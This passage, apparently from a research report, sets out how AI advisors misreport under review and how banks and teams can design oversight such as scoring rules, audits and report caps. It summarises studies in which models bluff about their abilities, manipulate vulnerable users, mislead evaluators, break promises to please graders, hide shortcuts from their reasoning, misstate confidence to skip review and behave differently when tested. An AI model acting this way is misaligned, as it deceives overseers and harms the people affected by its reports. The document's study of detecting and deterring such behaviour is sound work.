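To see why scepticism has limits, suppose an able agent gets 100 tasks, 80 easy and 20 hard, and bluffs on 56% of the hard ones. Each easy task that the engineer delegates brings her 0.25 more than doing it herself, for a total gain of 20. She also delegates the 11 hard tasks it bluffs on and loses 0.45 on each, or about 5 in total. Knowing the bluffing rate doesn't help her avoid this loss, because the hard tasks look exactly like the easy ones. Since the agent succeeds at 76% of the tasks it claims it can do, she should still accept every claim.

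Scepticism is more useful against a less able agent, which gets 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. At the same bluffing rate, the engineer gains 5 from the easy tasks but loses 20 on the 45 hard ones the agent claims it can do. If she knows this, she can avoid the net loss of 15 by not using the agent. She still misses the 5 she would have gained from honest reports.

A reviewer can subtract a constant exaggeration like the one Hasani Balyani and colleagues found. But if an advisor gives good and bad cases the same report, the reviewer can't use that report to tell them apart.

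The 68% and 71% are less certain than the measured bluffing rate. The calculation replaces the engineer with a formula that updates beliefs perfectly, which no real engineer does. The theory covers only two rounds, and the experiment measured only the first. Two thirds of the loss comes from the second round, where the calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff. The calculation also assumes that less able agents bluff as often as able ones. When Arghal and colleagues checked this in 20 situations with a different prompt, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when playing a less able agent than when playing an able one. All the results come from a single model.

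### How training creates the incentive

In the Confidence Game, a prompt gave the model its incentive. Two studies from 2024 showed that training can also create an incentive without anyone stating it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded models for positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A bank that tested its AI on an average loan officer could miss this behaviour.

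*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on a reward for true correctness. Models trained on the imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. The other reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test, made models more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, this reward didn't depend on how well the models explained their answers, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A company that compared the two kinds of model by approval rate could easily have chosen the less accurate kind.

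A model trained this way may report honestly because its developers want honesty, or because it expects honesty to score well. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases until what the developers want differs from what scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

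They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty, and for the other, these preferences were swapped. Changing only the grader's preference would have made the results ambiguous, because a helpful model might assume that its developers want whatever the grader rewards.

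Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Share of promises broken | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

Training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the relative influence of users, leadership and the law changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main coding tests and uncertain on the other two.

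None of these versions was a finished product, and safety training might have weakened the effect. But the model from the Confidence Game, gpt-oss-120b, also tended to follow the grader's preferences in a test of coding style. When the grader's preferences conflicted with someone else's, swapping the two sets of preferences moved the model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour. The shift was 86 points for a copy trained to cheat on tests.

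These results matter to a bank that retrains its AI on loan officers' decisions, because the officers then help grade the AI. An AI like the late version of o3 would be candid with them only while it believed that candour got its recommendations approved.

Penalties can also teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of them in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run that hid the reasoning from the training process,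 the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

A loan officer could have the same effect without meaning to. Suppose she refuses every applicant whose summary mentions a second mortgage, including those who can easily afford it. If the bank trains the AI on her refusals, the AI may learn to leave second mortgages out of its summaries while still recommending the same applicants.

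Reading an AI's reasoning is not enough to rule out distortion. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions discussed the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%. A bank learns more by checking whether the reports change when the AI has something to gain from changing them.

### Running the same cases with and without consequences

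The bank could start with 200 old loans whose outcomes it knows and whose files weren't in the AI's training data. An auditor first lists one important favourable fact and one important unfavourable fact from each file. For each loan, the AI then estimates the chance that the applicant missed a payment in the first year and writes the usual summary.

The AI then processes every file several times, starting afresh each time. Only one sentence of the instructions changes.

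| Version | What the sentence tells the AI | What the version is for |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Nobody will act on the report | Baseline |
| Archive, repeated | The same | Shows how much reports vary by chance |
| Veto | An officer will approve or refuse the loan, and the vendor earns a fee if she approves | Measures the effect of needing approval |
| Reversed fee | As above, but the vendor earns a fee if she refuses | Shows whether the distortion follows the money |
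| Full delegation | The bank will pay out whatever the AI recommends, and the vendor earns a fee on the loan | Separates the effect of the veto from the effect of the fee |

Everything else should stay the same, including the length of the prompt. The bank shouldn't call the AI strategic or tell it that reports may differ from the truth. The plain and game prompts in the mathematics experiment differed in all these ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the change came from the fee.

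For a company deciding whether to keep a veto, the most important comparison is between the veto and full-delegation versions. If the AI understates risk equally in both, the fee is probably responsible, and removing the veto won't make the reports more accurate. If it understates risk only when an officer can refuse, the veto is causing the distortion. The bank can also check which reports are distorted. A lean towards larger loans should make reports vaguer mainly for applicants the officer might seriously consider refusing, while pandering should lead the AI to favour the kinds of loan that officers usually approve.

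To check calibration, the bank compares the average predicted chance of a missed payment with the share of applicants who missed one. If the AI predicts an average of 6% in the veto version and 10% in the archive version, and 10% of applicants missed a payment, needing approval has made it too optimistic. The bank should also check whether applicants who missed a payment still get higher predictions than those who didn't, because an AI that predicted 10% for everybody would be right on average but wouldn't help the officer tell applicants apart.

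To check for omissions, the bank counts how many of the auditor's facts appear in the summaries. Suppose the archive summaries include 90% of both the favourable and the unfavourable facts. If the veto summaries include 88% of the favourable facts but only 75% of the unfavourable ones, the AI is leaving out bad news. If both figures fall to 80%, the summaries have probably just become shorter.

With 200 files, the bank could measure a fall from 90% to 75% with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Adding new files would improve precision more than running the same ones many more times. Arghal and colleagues had 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions, and their estimates of the gap between confidence and accuracy still have a margin of error of about four points.

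The bank should also repeat the test with different descriptions of the officer, such as one who is new or one who has 60 files to clear by the evening. An AI that had learned to target particular people, as in Williams and Carroll's experiments, might be candid with most officers and mislead only a few.

### What would count against a strategic explanation

If the AI is equally overconfident in every version, the simplest explanation is miscalibration, meaning that it misjudges its own accuracy whatever is at stake. This was half the problem in the mathematics experiment, where the model was already overconfident by 9.6 percentage points before any fee was mentioned. Changing the reviewer's decision rights won't affect a stable error like this, but she can correct it by discounting the AI's confidence.

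Reversing the fee helps rule out other explanations. If the AI makes applicants look better when the vendor profits from approval and worse when the vendor profits from refusal, the incentive is affecting its reports. If both fees make applicants look better, the AI is probably reacting to something else, such as the mention of an officer or of money. If its reports become less accurate in both versions, that suggests the AI is distracted.

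An AI can respond to incentives without matching the theory in detail. In the Confidence Game, the model bluffed more when the first round counted for most of its payoff. Its bluffing rate rose by 12 percentage points in situations where one failure would have ruined its reputation, roughly where the theory predicts a rise. The rate rose by 16 points where its reputation was safe, although the theory predicts no change there because the agent should already bluff every time. The model responded to the stakes without working out the equilibrium, so a designer shouldn't use the equilibrium to forecast how often a particular AI will misreport.

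Role-play is harder to rule out, because an AI playing a salesperson would also let the fee influence its reports. The post *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini tends to play along when it recognises a scenario as fictional, even if its role is a misaligned AI. When it realises that it is being tested, it usually behaves more safely, but it sometimes misbehaves because it thinks the test measures its ability to deceive. Højmark and colleagues also saw models choose what users wanted because they expected graders to reward it.

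A good result could therefore mean only that the AI recognised the test. To make this less likely, the bank can take reports that officers have already received in ordinary work and have the same AI write new reports on the same files for the archive. If the originals contain fewer unfavourable facts than the new ones, an artificial scenario is unlikely to explain the difference.

The bank could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an AI is merely miscalibrated when it has learned in training to make every applicant look good. If the AI does this whatever its instructions say about fees, it will give the same inflated reports in all five versions. To catch this, the bank needs to keep earlier copies of the AI and run the same files through each of them. If the AI understates risk more after each round of training on officers' approvals, but not after training on repayments, the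 approvals are the likely cause.

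## Setting up review so that honest reports pay

If training on approvals has taught an AI to understate risk, the bank can reward it for something other than approval. The bank can also limit how much any single report affects a decision, or change what its officers see and when.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

The obvious alternative to rewarding approval is to reward accuracy. Suppose the AI reports the probability that an applicant will repay, and the bank later scores that report against what happened. A scoring rule is proper if the AI can't expect a higher score from reporting something other than what it believes, and strictly proper if it would always expect a lower one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that a flat payment of $5 is proper but gives no reason to be accurate.

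The quadratic score is strictly proper. It equals twice the probability the AI gave to what actually happened, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities it gave to each outcome. If the AI reports 80% and the applicant repays, it scores 1.6 − 0.68 = 0.92. If the applicant defaults, it scores 0.4 − 0.68 = −0.28. When the true chance is q and the AI reports p, its expected score is

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

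Any error in the reported probability therefore lowers the AI's average score by twice the square of that error. If the true chance is 80%, an honest report scores 0.68 on average and a report of 90% scores 0.66.

This works for the weather because a forecast has no effect on whether it rains, but it fails when the forecast determines which outcome anyone sees. Suppose a coding agent knows two fixes for a bug. Fix A works with probability 0.8 and fix B with probability 0.1. The manager tries whichever fix the agent reports as more likely to work, and the agent's score counts only that fix.

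If the agent is honest, she tries A and the agent expects a score of 0.68. If it reports 0.1 for B and 0 for A, she tries B, and the agent expects 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. It scores better with the bad fix because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a probable success. The lie about A doesn't lower its score, since nobody finds out whether A would have worked. Chen and colleagues give a similar example with solar and wind power, and credit the point to Othman and Sandholm.

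### What a refusal should score

A veto creates the same problem, because the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose all loans are the same size and the officer approves anyone whose reported chance of repaying is at least 90%. If a refusal scores zero, the AI scores zero for honestly reporting an applicant's 70% chance. Reporting 90% gets the loan approved and gives the AI an expected score of 0.58 − 0.08 = 0.50, so it inflates its report.

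Subtracting 1 from every forecast's score would not change a weather forecaster's incentive, but it reverses the AI's. Even an applicant with a 95% chance now brings the AI −0.095 on average, while a refusal brings zero, so the AI scores best by getting everyone refused.

The bank can avoid both problems by keeping the original score for approved applicants and giving every refusal the score the AI would expect from a borderline applicant, one with a 90% chance, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. For an applicant with a 70% chance, the AI then scores 0.82 if the officer refuses and expects at most 0.50 if she approves. For one with a 95% chance, it expects 0.905 if she approves. The AI therefore reports every applicant on the correct side of the 90% cutoff and gives the exact chance for those above it. It still has no reason to be precise about those below it, since reports of 70% and 20% both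 score 0.82.

This depends on knowing the officer's real standard. If she refuses anyone below 95%, the AI will report 95% for an applicant with a 92% chance, because that earns 0.851. It also assumes the AI has no other stake in the decision. If the vendor earns a fee on approved loans, a refusal must also pay an amount equal to that fee. Chen and colleagues describe Boutilier's work on such payments, which compensate an expert when the decision goes against its preference.

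### Trying options the reviewer would reject

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision maker who wants honest forecasts about every option almost always has to give each option some chance of being tried. She then divides the score for the option she tries by the chance it had of being picked. They compare her to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will study everything equally only if any question might be marked and the questions less likely to be marked are worth more.

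Suppose the manager tries the fix with the higher reported chance 95% of the time and the other fix 5% of the time. An honest agent expects 0.95 × (0.68/0.95) from A and 0.05 × (0.82/0.05) from B, or 1.50 in total. The earlier lie, reporting 0 for A and 0.1 for B, now brings it 0.22. Even the highest-scoring way to steer her towards B, reporting about 0.45 for both fixes with B slightly ahead, brings only 1.01.

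To keep the reports honest, the manager must sometimes choose the worse fix, B, which lowers her chance of success from 80% to 76.5%. The agent's score also becomes more erratic. Because she chooses B only 5% of the time, the score for B is multiplied by twenty, so a report of 10% for B earns 19.6 if B fails and −12.4 if it works. Trying B less often would reduce her chance of success by less but make the score even more erratic.

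Under a veto, the reviewer would have to accept some recommendations she wants to reject. (With the random vetoes described earlier, she rejects some good ones instead.) If the bank would normally refuse 200 of 1,000 applicants, it might lend to one in 50 of those 200, making four loans it expects to go badly. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to do this may not be credible. From the four loans, the bank would at least learn how applicants it normally refuses turn out, which it can't learn from the rest of its records. No one should approve a command to wipe a live database for this purpose, but a software team can often test rejected patches on a copy of the system.

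### Sharing the result, or scoring one advisor against another

Chen and colleagues also consider asking the expert only for a recommendation and paying it a share of the profit. If the vendor received 2% of whatever the bank gained or lost on each loan, its AI would do best by recommending the loans that are best for the bank, and nobody would have to choose at random. The result holds for a single expert who doesn't mind risk. However, the vendor would wait years for its money. An AI that shares the bank's aims may also still slant its summary if it expects the officer to misread it.

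With two AI advisors, the bank can score each against the other. In one scheme in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the manager averages the two forecasts and picks the option that looks best, and each advisor gets its own score minus the other's. If both advisors steer the manager towards fix B, they both score 0.82, so each nets zero. If one reports 0 for A and the other reports 0.8, the average is 0.4, so the manager still tries A, and the advisor that reported 0 finishes 1.28 behind. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) reaches a related result for lending. Advisors who report at the same time, without seeing each other's reports, can't be sure which decision will follow, and this uncertainty can replace the random choice.

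Two copies of the same model would be poor rivals because, if both overrate the same applicant, their scores are equal and neither loses anything. The scheme also needs a formula to combine the forecasts, since the reviewers in the Hong Kong experiment tended to ignore both advisors when the advisors disagreed with each other.

All these schemes assume that someone can reward or penalize the AI based on its score, through its training or the vendor's contract, but many users can't. Arghal and colleagues note that the engineer in the Confidence Game can't either, because the agent collects its fee whatever happens.

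### Capping what an extreme report can do

A reviewer who can't change the AI's rewards can still limit the damage from a false report. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies an advisor that reports its true belief with a known probability and might otherwise report anything. The reviewer wants the rule that does best when the dishonest reports are as harmful to her as possible. Under that rule, she takes reports inside a "trust region" at face value and treats any report outside it as if it were at the nearest edge.

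Suppose repayment and default are equally likely beforehand, and an honest AI's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The officer's decision is symmetrical, so that over-optimism costs her as much as over-pessimism. The most harmful AI reports a very low chance for applicants above 50% and a very high chance for those below. The lower edge of the region has to equal the true average chance among everyone whose reported chance is at or below it. If α is the probability that the AI is honest and l is the lower edge, the paper's conditions reduce to

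4αl² + 4(1 − α)l = 3(1 − α).

When α is 0.9, l is 0.24. Out of 1,000 reports, 900 are honest, and about 215 of those are below 24%, with an average of 12%. Another 50 are falsely low and concern applicants whose true chance averages 75%. Together these 265 applicants have an average chance of 24%, so an officer who hears "2%" is right to treat it as "24%".

| Chance that the AI is honest | Reports taken at face value | Honest reports that the rule changes |
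|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | None | All |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 90% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% | 72% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 48% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 16% |

The cap keeps the AI's report from outweighing what the officer knows herself. Suppose the AI reports a 99% chance of repayment, but she has learned something about the applicant that is five times as common among people who default as among people who repay. If she took the report at face value, as odds of 99 to 1, she would still put the chance of repayment at 95%. With the report capped at 76%, or about 3 to 1, she would put it at 39%.

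The last column of the table shows that even when the AI is honest nine times in ten, the rule discards some of the information in nearly half of its honest reports. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that an organisation could also send extreme outputs for further tests or a second opinion, which would recover some of that information.

The reviewer doesn't have to commit to this rule in advance, as she would to random vetoes. Dworczak and Smolin show that, under mild conditions, she would make the same decisions case by case if she expected the most harmful reports. But capping doesn't remove every incentive to misreport. An AI that wants approval no longer gains by reporting 99% instead of 80%, but it still gains by reporting 76% when it believes 50%. The bank also has to guess how likely its AI is to be honest, and the model assumes a more harmful AI than one that only wants loans approved.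 A bank worried only about overselling might cap just the high reports, although the paper doesn't prove that this is best.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that a reviewer who can only approve or reject, and who has no evidence of her own, should follow all of the AI's advice or none of it. A cap therefore doesn't help her. In the inspection example, good changes gain 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 per submission and bad ones lose 0.3 × 10 = 3. Their threshold for following the agent is the larger figure divided by the sum of the two, 4.2/7.2, or 58%. If the agent is more than 58% likely to be honest, the manager should follow it every time. Otherwise she should ignore it and approve everything.

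### When to show the AI's assessment

Some cases may not need a reviewer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) gives a simple way to find them, which is to measure how often people reach the right answer after seeing each level of confidence the AI can report. Suppose an AI is 95% sure that a statement is true, and people who see this classify such statements correctly 88% of the time. If the AI's confidence is accurate, acting on its answer directly would be right 95% of the time, so adding a reviewer lowers accuracy.

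Agarwal and colleagues tested this online with people who judged whether statements were true or false. When the AI was confident, people did worse than they would have by agreeing with it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, together with its assessment. Leaving out the assessment made almost no difference. The AI was GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, people would still handle a substantial share of the cases but barely improve on full automation.

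When a person had to make every decision, as under a veto, seeing the AI's assessment clearly helped. A "stoplight" version with only three levels did about as well as the exact probability. A bank that suspects its AI of exaggerating might prefer the stoplight because coarse categories leave less room for small exaggerations.

The method assumes that the AI states its confidence accurately, but automation gives a strategic AI a reason to misstate it. If every loan rated above 90% skips review, an AI that wants loans approved will rate more of them above 90%. In the mathematics experiment, the model's most confident answers were right less often in the game than when the researchers asked plainly, so a threshold based on plain questions would let too many errors through. The bank should set the threshold from outcomes recorded while the AI knew that confident cases skipped review, and keep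 checking a random sample of those cases.

An AI can also be confidently wrong when it has no incentive to mislead. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) got its highest accuracy from a rule that used the AI's answer when its top choice was well ahead of the second, and the person's answer otherwise. The paper reused existing answers, so it treats this result only as a benchmark, and it warns that a confidence figure can't reveal every failure. More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that some detailed displays made people check less and rely more on the language model and its uncertainty cues.

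### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If a reviewer records her own decision before seeing the AI's advice, the AI can't influence that decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a study, *To Trust or to Think*, which found that steps designed to make people think for themselves can reduce over-reliance on AI. Recording a first answer also shows the bank which decisions the AI changed and whether it improved them.

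A first judgement helps only if it rests on something the AI didn't write. If the loan officer decides from the AI's summary, and the summary leaves out a second mortgage, her independent decision will miss it too. She would need to read the bank statements themselves, which takes longer than ten minutes, so the bank might have her do this for a random sample of applications.

People who commit to an answer may also defend it too stubbornly, as the pathologists often did. Asking for their answer first may therefore prevent some wrong approvals but cause some wrong refusals. Almog used this order in the video-call experiment and let participants switch only when the AI disagreed with them. They also learned beforehand that the AI was right 85% of the time but could miss images that looked easy to a person, so that one obvious mistake wouldn't destroy their trust in it. A bank could give its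 officers a similar warning. Its performance reviews should also exclude records of who switched, so that officers don't resist the AI to look skilled.

Agarwal and colleagues raise another difficulty. If a system combines the reviewer's first judgement with the AI's assessment, the reviewer may exaggerate to get her way. She then has a reason to misreport, as the advisor does, so her reports need checking too.

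### Auditing approvals as well as refusals

Loan officers learn to refuse applicants if the bank investigates only bad loans, and to approve them if it questions only refusals. The models predict that when officers learn to refuse, the AI will give vaguer reports on more applicants. An auditor therefore has to reread some approvals and some refusals, and weight the results in the same way as scores for rarely tried options.

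Suppose officers approve 900 applications and refuse 100. The auditor rereads one in 50 approvals (18 files) and one in five refusals (20 files), and finds three wrong approvals and five wrong refusals. Each wrong approval in the sample represents 50 overall, and each wrong refusal represents five, so the auditor estimates 150 wrong approvals and 25 wrong refusals. Both estimates are rough because the auditor reread so few files, but the raw counts would wrongly suggest that refusals are the bigger problem.

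Audits can also deter the AI, if its reward depends on them. Unlike a manager, an auditor with a fixed quota of files isn't tempted to stop checking once the agent is honest. But rare audits need large penalties. In the inspection example, a penalty of 4 is enough only if someone checks more than 20% of submissions. At a rate of 2%, the penalty has to exceed 49. The agent would receive the same penalty for honest mistakes, which might teach it to submit very little.

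An auditor can do more if each recommendation comes with a claim she can test. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it. The bank's AI might recommend a loan and add that it would have advised refusal if the applicant's other debts were above €20,000. The auditor raises the debts to €25,000 in a copy of the file and runs the AI again. If it still recommends the loan, the stated condition was false. Lumbroso also describes a convention that makes an agent list what it did not verify. An officer with ten minutes to review a file could start with that list.

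Ordinary explanations are less useful. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Kim and colleagues later found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. Lumbroso's own evidence for the proposal is a few illustrative projects, so nobody yet knows whether the proposal catches more errors in routine review.

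Officers should give a short reason for approvals as well as refusals, so that refusing takes no more effort than approving. Recording the reasons for overrides also matters. Virginia didn't require judges to record, in a form others could assess, why they departed from a risk score, and Lumbroso notes that the racial pattern in those departures became visible only in a later statistical study.

### Telling reviewers how they did

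Reviewers seldom find out which of their approvals were mistakes. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, tried to change this in a pilot study with 180 people. An assistant gave each participant a recommendation and indicated how uncertain it was, and the participant could accept it or pay a cost to verify it. When participants learned the result after every item and earned a score for their own decisions, they verified more often. According to Arghal and colleagues, they accepted roughly half as many wrong recommendations without verifying them.

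The pilot combined feedback with a score, so it can't show how much either would achieve alone. The assistant also followed a fixed rule for reporting uncertainty, whereas an AI that learned from its reviewers might respond to closer review. In the inspection example, suppose feedback cuts the share of bad changes a manager blindly accepts from 90% to 45%, and verification always reveals the problem. The agent's average score for submitting a bad change falls from 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to 0.45 − 2.2 = −1.75, so training would push it to withhold bad changes.

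Doula and colleagues gave feedback after every item. A coding team can often give feedback within minutes by running tests, but a bank would wait a year or more to see whether an applicant repays. The bank could get closer to item-by-item feedback by mixing in old applications with known outcomes and telling officers straight away when they miss a seeded error.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires less than this. Overseers must be able to override an output or stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when a system makes recommendations for people to decide on. The rules apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027.

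The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't address how an AI's reports might change in response to review. A bank could give its officers a reject button and a training session on automation bias without learning whether they catch any errors. But the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and results from audits and seeded-error tests would be much better evidence of that than a log of approvals.

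### A checklist for setting up review

| Step | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Choose what happens after a rejection before deciding who may reject | The AI blurs its reports on cases where the default is tempting |
| Reward the AI for outcomes, and keep approvals out of its training | The AI learns what reviewers accept |
| Give a refusal the score of a borderline case, plus any fee the vendor loses | The AI inflates forecasts to get approval, or seeks refusals to avoid a bad score |
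| Try a few rejected options where a mistake is cheap | Nobody learns whether rejections were right |
| Cap extreme forecasts, or send them for a second check | One false claim of near-certainty outweighs everything the reviewer knows |
| Let confident cases skip review only if their outcomes support it | The AI claims confidence to avoid review |
| For a sample of cases, have reviewers decide from the original documents first | The AI's summary shapes the judgement that is meant to check it |
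| Audit approvals and refusals at fixed rates, and weight the results | Reviewers and the AI adapt to whichever side nobody checks |
| Make approving and refusing take the same effort | Reviewers notice errors but let them pass |
| Tell reviewers quickly about the errors they missed | Reviewers accept bad advice without checking it |
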